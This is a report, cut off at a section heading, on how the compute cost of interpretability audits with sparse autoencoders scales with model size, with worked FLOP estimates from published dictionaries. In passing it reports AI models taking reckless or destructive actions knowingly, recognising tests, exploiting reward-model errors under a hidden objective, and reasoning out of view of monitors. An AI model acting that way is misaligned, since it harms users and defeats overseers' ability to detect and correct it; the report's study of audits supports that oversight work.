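# How the cost of interpretability audits would scale to larger AI models

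## What an interpretability audit costs, and compared with what

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal activity, as well as the text it produces, for signs of dangerous goals or capabilities. In ordinary safety testing, a tester sends prompts and grades the answers. But a model can give acceptable answers for reasons that would not hold elsewhere, for instance because it has recognised that it is being tested. At least one developer, Anthropic, now also examines the internals of its models before release. It experimented with several interpretability methods as practical tools in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a section on model internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment.

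Interpretability audits use computing power, and the models they examine keep growing. If the cost of an audit grows more slowly than the cost of training, audits become cheaper relative to training with each generation, but if it grows faster, a thorough audit will eventually cost as much as the model did. No developer has published the full cost of auditing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), so an estimate has to start from the steps of an audit and the resources each one uses.

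### The steps of an audit

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token. These numbers are called activations, and the length of the list is the model's width. The auditor first runs the model over a large body of text and saves the activations at one or more sites. A site is a place in the model, such as the output of a particular layer, where the auditor will train a dictionary.

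Even this first step can become a serious engineering job. Anthropic reports in a post on interpretability engineering that its data had reached 100 terabytes by the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper on a small single-layer model. The team split the work of shuffling the data into parallel jobs, each of which had to read the whole dataset to write out its own share, and the running time went from hours to days.

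The raw numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because a single neuron tends to respond to several kinds of thing (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space and using only a few directions at once. A feature is one such direction, learned from data, that should stand for one concept. Some papers call it a "latent". A dictionary is the whole set of features for one site.

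The usual tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active features at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the version that Anthropic applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized commercial model in early 2024. It has two parts. The encoder takes the activations *x* for one token and computes a strength for each of *F* features:

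$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(w_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot x + b_i^{\text{enc}}\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the feature directions:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, w_i^{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offsets *b* to make a loss as small as possible, on average over the recorded activations:

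$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert w_i^{\text{dec}} \rVert$$

The first term measures how much the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. The second grows with the total strength of the active features, so training drives most features to zero on any given token. λ controls how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, out of as many as 34 million.

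Audits often use two tools related to the SAE, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, and predicts the MLP's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also help predict the MLP outputs of all later layers.

A new feature has no label, so the auditor collects the texts on which it is most active and has another language model write a short description of what it responds to. These labels need checking. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade, from 0 to 3, how well a feature's description fitted the texts on which it fired. One of their features responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to a picture of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

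A feature can be active without affecting the answer, so the next step is to trace circuits, one prompt at a time. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete, about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and studied the answer "Sacramento". They switched features off and measured how much each one affected the answer. The five with the largest effect represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, yet the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by strength of activation. A list of the ten most active features would have included only three of the ten with the largest effect. Attribution, which uses gradients to estimate each feature's influence, identified eight. The researchers acknowledge that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, and on other prompts the same method found little of interest. An attribution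 graph extends this idea by mapping how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt.

The audit produces a report, such as the system card for Claude Mythos 5. In it, Anthropic states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware during those actions that they are transgressive. An outside tester could document the actions but would have trouble establishing that awareness.

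### Targeted and comprehensive audits

How much of this an auditor does depends on the question. A targeted audit uses a few dictionaries and prompts to answer specific questions. Anthropic describes one in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The team trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and used an automated pipeline to find features for a prepared list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). The team then sampled transcripts from the later stages of training, took each feature's highest activation on each transcript, and flagged the transcripts that reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Software based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading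 about deception. People then reviewed the most concerning groups by hand.

Such an audit uses much of its compute at the start, on dictionary learning. Templeton and colleagues call this a one-time cost because, once the dictionary exists, finding the features for a new question usually takes one prompt or a few. A new model needs a new dictionary, so a developer has to repeat the dictionary learning for each generation of models.

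The argument for going further is that a targeted audit can miss things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that dictionary learning is attractive because it needs no predefined list of properties. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for internal conflict that was active just before Claude 3 Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, and they doubt that they would have thought to look for it. An auditor who searches for a prepared list of concepts gives up part of that advantage, though Anthropic did add features to its Mythos Preview list as it came across them. An audit of a single layer can also miss important computation, which may happen in earlier or later layers. A comprehensive audit, which tries to decompose and label every layer, is the kind whose cost might approach the cost of training.

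### Counting the compute

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. By the usual rule of thumb each parameter takes 2 FLOP per token when the model runs forward and another 4 when training works backward through the network to correct it, which gives

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

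Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a given token. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model stores many alternative blocks of parameters and sends each token through only a few, so it stores far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

The same rule covers an SAE. Its encoder has one weight for every pair of feature and activation dimension, and so does its decoder, for a total of 2 × features × width. At 6 FLOP each:

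$$\text{dictionary compute} \approx 12 \times \text{features} \times \text{width} \times \text{dictionary tokens, per site}$$

Templeton and colleagues also report that, at a fixed width, compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. The constant 12 assumes that the hardware does all the arithmetic, including the part for inactive features, so an implementation that skips that part can use less compute.

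"Dictionary tokens" in this formula counts every activation that the SAE trains on, including repeats. The cost of recording depends only on the number of distinct activations, which can be far smaller. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) held the length of SAE training fixed on Llama-3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) and varied the number of distinct activations. An SAE with 32,000 features, trained for 1.28 billion tokens on 40 million distinct activations replayed 32 times, came within half a percentage point of the best run's explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces). Replay reduces the cost of running the model and storing activations, but not the cost of training the dictionary.

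Audit overhead is audit compute divided by the compute used to train the audited model. It equals one at parity, when the audit uses as much compute as training did. The ratio leaves out disk space and the hours people spend reading results, which have to be counted separately. The training formula covers only the main training run, so any further training increases the denominator.

All worked examples use one invented dense model, the reference model, which has 100 billion parameters, a width of 10,240 and 80 layers. Training it on 10 trillion tokens took 6e24 FLOP (a 6 followed by 24 zeros). For a targeted audit, training a single dictionary of one million features on one billion tokens would take about 1.2e20 FLOP, or 0.002 per cent of the model's training compute. Running the model forward over a billion distinct tokens would take another 2e20 FLOP. Both figures are this report's own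 calculations from the formulas above, using round numbers for the dictionary size and token count.

### The open question

The worry that comprehensive audits would take too much compute goes back to Templeton and colleagues in May 2024. They used dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of all the features. They wrote that getting every feature in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They called this untenable and said the field must find significantly more efficient algorithms.

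That was an informed judgement, but outsiders cannot check it because the paper does not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and states that its team had no estimate of how many features the model contains. The cost formulas make the judgement believable. With a dictionary of 34 million features on each of the reference model's 80 layers, the audit reaches parity once each dictionary trains on about 18 billion tokens. This figure is again original arithmetic and leaves out recording and labelling.

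Sharkey and colleagues were less definite in January 2025. They write that a dictionary will probably be expensive to train relative to the original model, because it typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. Costs rise as models grow, but they say it is unclear whether the relative cost grows faster or slower than linearly. They explain in a footnote that researchers had applied these methods to various layers, but no public attempt had covered every vector space in a model, meaning every place where activations could be recorded. They suggest designing models to be easy to decompose, so that developers would not have to pay for a separate decomposition after training.

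"Sub- or supra-linear" most naturally describes how fast audit compute grows relative to training compute. Nobody has measured the exponent relating the two, so the values used here are invented. If audit compute grows as training compute raised to the power 0.8, a training run 100 times larger needs about 40 times as much audit compute, and the overhead (audit compute divided by training compute) falls to 0.4 times what it was. If the exponent is 1.2, audit compute grows about 250-fold and the overhead rises to 2.5 times what it was.

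Parameter counts alone cannot settle the matter. In a standard dense model with one dictionary per layer, the two cost formulas combine into

$$\text{overhead} \approx \frac{\text{parameters per dictionary}}{\text{parameters per layer}} \times \frac{\text{dictionary tokens}}{\text{training tokens}}$$

and the number of layers cancels out. On the reference model, a dictionary of one million features has about 16 times as many parameters as the layer it describes, which is the situation that concerned Sharkey and colleagues. If it trains on one billion tokens, though, it sees only one ten-thousandth of what the model saw, and all 80 dictionaries together cost about 0.16 per cent of training. So the crux is empirical. For overhead to rise with model size, either the number of features has to grow faster than the width, or dictionaries have to train on a growing share of the model's own token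 count.

No published work appears to have answered the question since. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a January 2026 survey, still calls computational cost a major barrier to the wider use of SAEs, and notes that layers, width and candidate features all increase with model size. That explains why the cost rises, but not how it compares with the cost of training. Koriagin and colleagues provide some evidence on one of the missing quantities. In their longest training runs, each doubling of the dictionary roughly doubled the number of distinct activations it needed, which suggests that the two factors in the overhead formula may rise together. However, their largest dictionary had about 128,000 features and their largest models had 8 billion parameters, far below the sizes at which parity would be a concern.

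## What published dictionaries and audits have cost

Other groups have trained much larger dictionaries than Koriagin and colleagues did. The dictionaries with the most features each cover one layer of a proprietary model. A few groups have covered every layer, but only in open models with at most 35 billion parameters, and most of their dictionaries are far smaller. An estimate for a comprehensive audit of a large model has to combine both kinds of evidence.

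### Single layers of large models

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries of May 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because early training methods wasted so much compute. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and counted a feature as dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of the features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had less than five times as many working features as the middle one, despite being more than eight times its size. Under the dictionary formula, dead features take as much arithmetic as live ones, so about two thirds of the largest dictionary's compute was going to dead features by the end of training.

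Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI largely fixed the problem of dead features in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, using a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. In tests without any precautions, up to 90 per cent of features died. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature initially read from the same direction it wrote to, and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. These changes reduced the dead share to 7 per cent in the GPT-4 dictionary, leaving about 15 million live features, compared with about 12 million in an Anthropic dictionary twice the size.

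Even so, the GPT-4 dictionary missed a lot. When Gao and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. An auditor who relied on this dictionary would be working from a noticeably degraded copy of the model, so the dictionary's cost is probably a low estimate of what a faithful decomposition of that layer would cost.

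OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width, but training the same dictionary on one layer of the reference model would take about 7.9e22 FLOP, or 1.3 per cent of the compute used to train the model. Covering all 80 layers would take about 105 per cent. The earlier example, with one million features and one billion tokens per layer, took only 0.16 per cent because it used one-sixteenth as many features and one-fortieth as many tokens. These figures are this report's own calculations.

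### Every layer of smaller models

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, was the first large open suite. It contains more than 400 SAEs trained on the Gemma 2 models, with more than 30 million features in total. The SAEs cover every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions at three sites: the output of the attention heads (which move information between tokens), the output of the MLP, and the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to). They also cover three layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Lieberum and colleagues explain that they covered whole models because tracing circuits requires dictionaries throughout the model.

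Two months later, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1 8B in *Llama Scope*. Each of the model's 32 layers has four dictionaries with 32,000 features and four with 128,000. By the dictionary formula, training the full set takes about 1.0e21 FLOP per billion tokens, which is about 0.14 per cent of the compute for pretraining Llama-3.1 8B on 15 trillion tokens (again, this report's own calculation).

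He and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries trained on the base model still worked on the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Replacing the activations after layer 15 with the larger dictionary's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.162 on the base model and by 0.090 on the fine-tuned one. Only the dictionaries for the final layer transferred badly. The researchers caution that the smaller increase may be because errors matter less on chat data, rather than because the dictionaries fit the fine-tuned model better. Still, an auditor may not need to train a full new set for every fine-tuned version, which would lower costs because developers often fine-tune one base model several times.

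Google DeepMind trained the dictionaries in its next suite, *Gemma Scope 2*, on the base versions of Gemma 3 and then fine-tuned them on chat data (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The suite covers five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and adds transcoders at every layer and some dictionaries that span several layers. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports a total of over 1 trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times the storage of the first suite.

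Training a trillion dictionary parameters at 6 FLOP per parameter per token takes 6e21 FLOP per billion tokens. McDougall and colleagues largely kept the first suite's training methods. If they also trained each dictionary on about 8 billion tokens, the total would be near 5e22 FLOP. That is about 2 per cent of the compute needed to train a 27-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, as Google did for the largest Gemma 3. This report's estimate is rough because the fine-tuned dictionaries probably needed fewer tokens, and Google DeepMind does not say whether its trillion parameters include every variant.

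The newest of the open suites is the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for Alibaba's Qwen models. It covers only the residual stream, but does so at every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters, two of them mixture-of-experts models. Almost no features were dead by the end of training. The team's account of the training doesn't include token counts or compute.

### Models above 100 billion parameters

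The interpretability company Goodfire has trained dictionaries on two very large open models. In 2025 it released two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, one trained on general reasoning text and the other on mathematics (Goodfire, *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*). The file names on the download page suggest that both are for layer 37 (Goodfire, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*).

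For the second model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, the company does report some of the computing time and storage it used. Goodfire's undated post *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens. Its engineers modified an inference server, the software that normally runs a model for users, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines finished in six hours and produced about 33 terabytes of compressed data.

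Recording activations from Kimi K2 took Goodfire 480 GPU-hours, or about 1,400 dollars at an assumed price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour. Recording uses a third as much compute per token as training does, and Kimi K2 was trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens, so the recording took roughly 0.006 per cent of the model's pretraining compute. (The dollar figure and the percentage are this report's own calculations.) Goodfire then trained an SAE on the recorded data and used its features to steer the model while it was reasoning. Goodfire's post does not give the number of features or the cost of training the SAE, which could easily exceed the cost of recording. The post does show that a small company can collect the data for a targeted audit of a trillion-parameter model overnight.

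The table collects the main starting points. "Est." marks original arithmetic, and a dash marks an empty cell.

| Model | Sites | Features per dictionary | Tokens per dictionary | Compute | Storage | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | – | – | – | Templeton and colleagues, 2024 |
| GPT-4 | One late layer | 16 million | 40 billion | 7.9e22 FLOP if the width is 10,240 (est.) | – | Gao and colleagues, 2024 |
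| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Every layer of 2B and 9B, three sites each | 16,000 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute | About 20 PiB | Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Every layer, four sites each | 32,000 and 128,000 | – | 1.0e21 FLOP per billion tokens (est.) | – | He and colleagues, 2024 |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Every layer, four sites each, and some multi-layer dictionaries | 16,000 to 1 million | – | 6e21 FLOP per billion tokens (est.) | About 110 petabytes | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
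| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | Every layer, one site each | 32,000 to 128,000 | – | 1.5e21 FLOP per billion tokens (est.) | – | *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | One layer | – | 3 billion | 480 GPU-hours for recording (est.) | About 33 terabytes | Goodfire, undated |

### Why Gemma Scope took 15 per cent

Gemma Scope is the best check on the dictionary formula because its developers published both the settings and the total compute. Lieberum and colleagues put that total at over 20 per cent of GPT-3's training compute. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts it at about 15 per cent of Gemma 2 9B's training compute. The second comparison excludes the compute used to generate distillation labels, the outputs of a larger model from which Gemma 2 9B learned.

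The two percentages, 20 per cent of GPT-3's training compute and 15 per cent of Gemma 2 9B's, come to about the same amount. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.15e23 FLOP, so 20 per cent is 6.3e22 FLOP. Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took 4.3e23 FLOP, so 15 per cent is 6.5e22 FLOP.

To compare the formula with this total, this report applied it to each group of dictionaries and added up the results. The calculation below uses the feature and token counts that Lieberum and colleagues list, with model widths of 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 for the three sizes of Gemma 2. It includes one dictionary for each combination of model, site and number of features, and omits a small set of transcoders.

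| Group | Dictionaries | Tokens each | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, every site, 131,000 features | 126 | 8 billion | 5.7e21 |
| Gemma 2 2B, every site, 65,000 features | 78 | 8 billion | 1.1e21 |
| Both models, selected layers, 1 million features | 6 | 16 billion | 3.6e21 |
| All others | 221 | 4 or 8 billion | 1.3e21 |
| Total | 431 | | 1.17e22 |

This is less than a fifth of the reported compute, mostly because it leaves out variants. Lieberum and colleagues trained several versions of each dictionary with different levels of sparsity, and released more than 2,000 dictionaries in all, about five for every one in the table. Five times 1.17e22 is 5.9e22 FLOP, within about 10 per cent of the reported figure. Recording explains little of the remainder, since running 16 billion tokens through the 9B model takes only about 3e20 FLOP. Trial runs may account for some of it.

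A timing in the same paper supports the constant 12 in the formula. One training step for a dictionary of 131,000 features processed 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which ran at about 50.8 per cent of their peak speed. If each chip's peak is 123 trillion FLOP per second, the step used about 2.25e13 FLOP, close to the 2.31e13 that the formula gives. At that pace, training one such dictionary on 8 billion tokens takes about a day on the same chips.

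Most of the 15 per cent went to dictionaries that an audit of Gemma 2 9B would not need. The suite includes dictionaries for other models, five levels of sparsity, and a range of sizes meant for research on how features split as dictionaries grow. Training one dictionary of 131,000 features at each of the 126 sites would take about 1.3 per cent of the model's training compute. Covering only the residual stream, at one site per layer, would take about 0.4 per cent.

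The 0.4 per cent figure may understate the cost of a comprehensive audit for two reasons. First, an auditor does not know the best sparsity in advance. Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations partly so that they could retrain dictionaries at different sparsities, and an auditor facing a new kind of model would probably have to do some retraining too. Second, most of the dictionaries are small. Training a dictionary with one million features on 16 billion tokens for every layer's residual stream, the largest settings in Gemma Scope, would raise the cost to about 7 per cent of training. The six dictionaries that already have one million features make up about 30 per cent of the total in the table, although they are only 1.4 per cent of the dictionaries.

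### What developers have done in real audits

The audits that developers describe are much narrower than these suites. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known practice audit at Anthropic. The researchers deliberately trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, then asked four teams who did not know this to investigate the model. Three teams found the hidden objective, using a mix of SAE features, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches through the training data. The fourth team failed; it could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data. The exercise is good evidence that access helps, but it does not isolate the value of a dictionary, because searching the training data also helped and costs far less.

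Anthropic later tried methods including SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles on Claude Opus 4.6. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card, the team for the Mythos Preview audit trained its single-layer dictionary on a snapshot of the model from post-training (the stage after pretraining, which shapes how a model behaves) and used gradients to find features that affected the model's behaviour. The learned features included "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to a companion page, *Section 4b*, the team also searched for concepts including distress and awareness of being tested.

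No developer has published the full cost of an audit, so the compute for a one-layer audit of the reference model can only be estimated as a range, from 0.002 per cent of training compute, as in the earlier small example, to 1.3 per cent, for a dictionary like GPT-4's. Both figures are this report's own calculations and exclude the transcripts, the automated sorting and the staff time needed to read the results. At the low end of the range, staff time may well cost more than the compute.

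Frequent model releases add to the cost of audits. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and described the model as an upgrade to Claude Opus 5. By December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cited a card for another model, Claude Mythos 5.2. At that pace, auditors could have to train new dictionaries several times a year, unless they can adapt an old one as McDougall and colleagues did for chat models.

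Lindsey also says that Anthropic's interpretability team, which warned in 2024 about the cost of finding every feature in every layer, has changed direction. Its main aim used to be to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misbehaviour and investigating incidents after the fact. One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide, since Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is a run of real incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, in which investigators needed to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Both reasons increase the demand for looking inside models, but they favour targeted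 audits over full decomposition.

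## How many features a larger model needs

A developer estimating the cost of an audit knows its model's width and number of layers, but not how many features each dictionary should have. Published dictionaries for single layers range from 16,000 to 34 million features. A larger dictionary takes more arithmetic per token and also needs more training tokens. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of features, a dictionary ten times larger takes 100 times as much computation to train. This is why the earlier estimates for covering every layer of the reference model were so far apart.

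### Reconstruction error on GPT-4

OpenAI's work on GPT-4 remains the most detailed study of how dictionaries improve with size. Gao and colleagues scored each dictionary by its normalised error, which is the squared difference between the rebuilt activations and the originals, divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that does no better than the average scores 1. For dictionaries that make the best use of a given compute budget, they found

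$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

where *C* is the compute spent on the dictionary, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The 0.09 is an irreducible error that remains however much compute the dictionary gets. The second term is the reducible error. It shrinks very slowly because the exponent is so small: doubling the compute removes about 6 per cent of it, and halving it takes about 3,800 times the compute (2 raised to the power 1/0.084).

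The table applies the formula to several budgets. The errors are original arithmetic.

| Dictionary compute, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute | Error from the formula | Within the fitted range? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000000001 | 0.41 | Yes |
| 0.0000001 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 0.00001 | 0.24 | Yes, near the top |
| 0.001 | 0.19 | No |
| 1 | 0.15 | No |

In the last row, training a dictionary for one layer takes as much compute as GPT-4's entire pretraining, but the error has fallen only from 0.24 to 0.15. That row is about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, so it illustrates how flat the curve is and should not be read as a forecast.

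Even the irreducible error is uncertain. Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries until they stopped improving, and fitted the final error to the number of features *n* and the number of features active on each token, *k*:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The first term falls as the dictionary grows, and it falls faster when more features are active at once. Halving it takes a dictionary about 23 times as large with 128 active features, and about 71 times as large with 32. The second term is the floor, which is about 0.20 with 32 active features and 0.16 with 512, well above the 0.09 in the compute formula. Under the compute formula, an auditor who wanted an error of 0.1 would need about 800 million times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Under the second formula, no dictionary with up to 512 active features could reach that error,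 however large it was. (These are again original calculations from the published fits.) The target is out of reach under both formulas, but because they disagree, neither is a safe guide to where improvement ends.

Larger dictionaries also needed more tokens to converge. The number grew roughly as *n* to the power 0.6 on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and 0.65 on GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, ten times as many features need about 4.5 times as many tokens, so compute rises about 45-fold, compared with 100-fold if tokens grew in proportion to features. Gao and colleagues point out that this pattern must break at some point, because if tokens grow more slowly than features, the average feature is active on fewer and fewer tokens and eventually has almost no examples to learn from. With an exponent of 0.65, each tenfold increase in dictionary size cuts the average feature's examples by more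 than half.

Anthropic found a similar pattern on Claude 3 Sonnet. As the compute budget increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues also warn that the trend may change at higher budgets, so projections for very large dictionaries should allow for an exponent of one.

OpenAI's most direct evidence on larger models comes from a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup and span about six orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Their error also fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew, so the gap in dictionary size between small and large models widens as an auditor requires more accuracy.

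This comparison is good evidence that a larger model needs more features, but weak evidence of how many more. Its dictionaries had on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 features, far fewer than the 16 million in the main GPT-4 dictionary. It also fixed the number of active features at 32, which may exaggerate the effect. If a larger model uses more concepts at once, that limit leaves more of its activity unexplained, and adding features to the dictionary does little to fix that. Koriagin and colleagues cite work showing that an inappropriate number of active features can also make the features themselves mix several concepts together.

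It is also hard to say how much error an audit can tolerate. GPT-4's dictionary scored only 10 per cent when measured by equivalent pretraining compute. On a measure used in earlier papers, the same dictionary recovered 98.2 per cent of the performance that GPT-4 loses when researchers set the layer's activations to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with pretraining compute because zeroing a layer does so much damage that even a poor dictionary scores well against it. A score of "98 per cent recovered" therefore does not mean that only 2 per cent of the model's ability is missing.

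### Rare concepts and large dictionaries

An auditor cannot tell from a reconstruction score which concepts are missing from a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues checked for missing concepts more directly, using London boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of individual streets in many of them, but in the dictionary of 34 million features, the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

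To test what determines whether a concept gets its own feature, researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They counted how often each name appeared in text resembling the dictionaries' training data. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a feature was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. After adjusting for the number of live features, the researchers found that the curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a feature were roughly the same for all three dictionaries.

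By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live features. Such a concept would appear only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens OpenAI used to train GPT-4's dictionary. Templeton and colleagues reason that if each concept must appear a fixed number of times in the training data for a dictionary to learn it, the number of training tokens must grow in proportion to the number of features.

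For one layer of the reference model, a dictionary with a billion features would have about 20 trillion parameters, 200 times as many as the model itself. Training it on 2,500 tokens per feature, the ratio used for GPT-4's dictionary, would take about 3.1e26 FLOP, or 51 times the compute used to train the model. If the number of tokens grew only as the number of features to the power 0.65, training the dictionary would still take 12 times the model's training compute. These are original calculations. If a comprehensive audit must give each of a billion concepts its own feature, Anthropic's 2024 conclusion that the compute required is untenable looks correct by a wide margin.

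An audit may not need a separate feature for every concept it looks for. The researchers chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names so that they could count them, and their results may not apply to deception or evasion of oversight, which have no such names. They also note that the reconstruction may still capture a concept that has no feature of its own. For instance, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. An auditor could still find the information, but would have to know which combination to look for.

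The safety-related features in the same paper suggest that an audit for broad dispositions could use a much smaller dictionary than an audit for specialised dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's examples for secrecy, sycophantic praise, unsafe code and internal conflict all come from the dictionary with one million features, while its examples for treacherous turns, hiding strength and producing biological weapons come from the one with 34 million. This fits the frequency rule, but it does not prove that the smaller dictionary lacked the second group of concepts, since the researchers were choosing illustrations.

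Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's own pretraining data, so they could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the dictionary's data or in the model's data mattered for finding its feature. If only the dictionary's data matters, an auditor could add text about dangerous subjects to it and find the related features with a smaller dictionary. If the model's training data matters too, the added text would help less.

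### Whether larger models have more features

The frequency rule makes larger models more expensive to audit only if they represent more concepts, including rarer ones. Theory sets no useful upper limit on the number of concepts a model can represent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that a layer can store a number of features exponential in its width, and that a simple linear readout can recover them, provided only a few are active at once. *Representational Capacity* (2026) explains that a space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions, so features can share it with little interference.

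An auditor can't predict how many features a model represents from its width alone, because the number also depends on how many features are in its training data. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) shows this in a toy model, which represents more features as it gets wider until it represents every feature in its data. The toy dataset has a fixed list of features, but nobody knows whether human text has anything similar or, if it does, how close today's models are to representing all of it.

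Scaling laws for language models can give a rough estimate of how fast the number of features grows. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) discusses an earlier theory that a model improves by learning separate units of knowledge or skill, starting with the most frequently useful. The paper uses this theory to guess how quickly the frequency of features falls off. If the theory holds and these units are the features, the number of features should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger would have ten times as many. This proportionality is this report's own inference, and the paper calls even its own use of the theory highly speculative. The number of features would then grow faster than the model's width, which only about doubles when a dense model's parameters grow tenfold and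 its width and depth increase by the same factor.

Direct tests are few and small. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of features grew with model size across four models from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The study also allowed more active features per token in wider models, so the comparison mixes two changes. Its method is also unusual in that it trains a single dictionary on activations from whichever layer matters most for each token. Together with the OpenAI series, this result makes it likely that larger models need larger dictionaries, but neither study gives an exponent that would justify projecting to a trillion-parameter model.

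### Features that split

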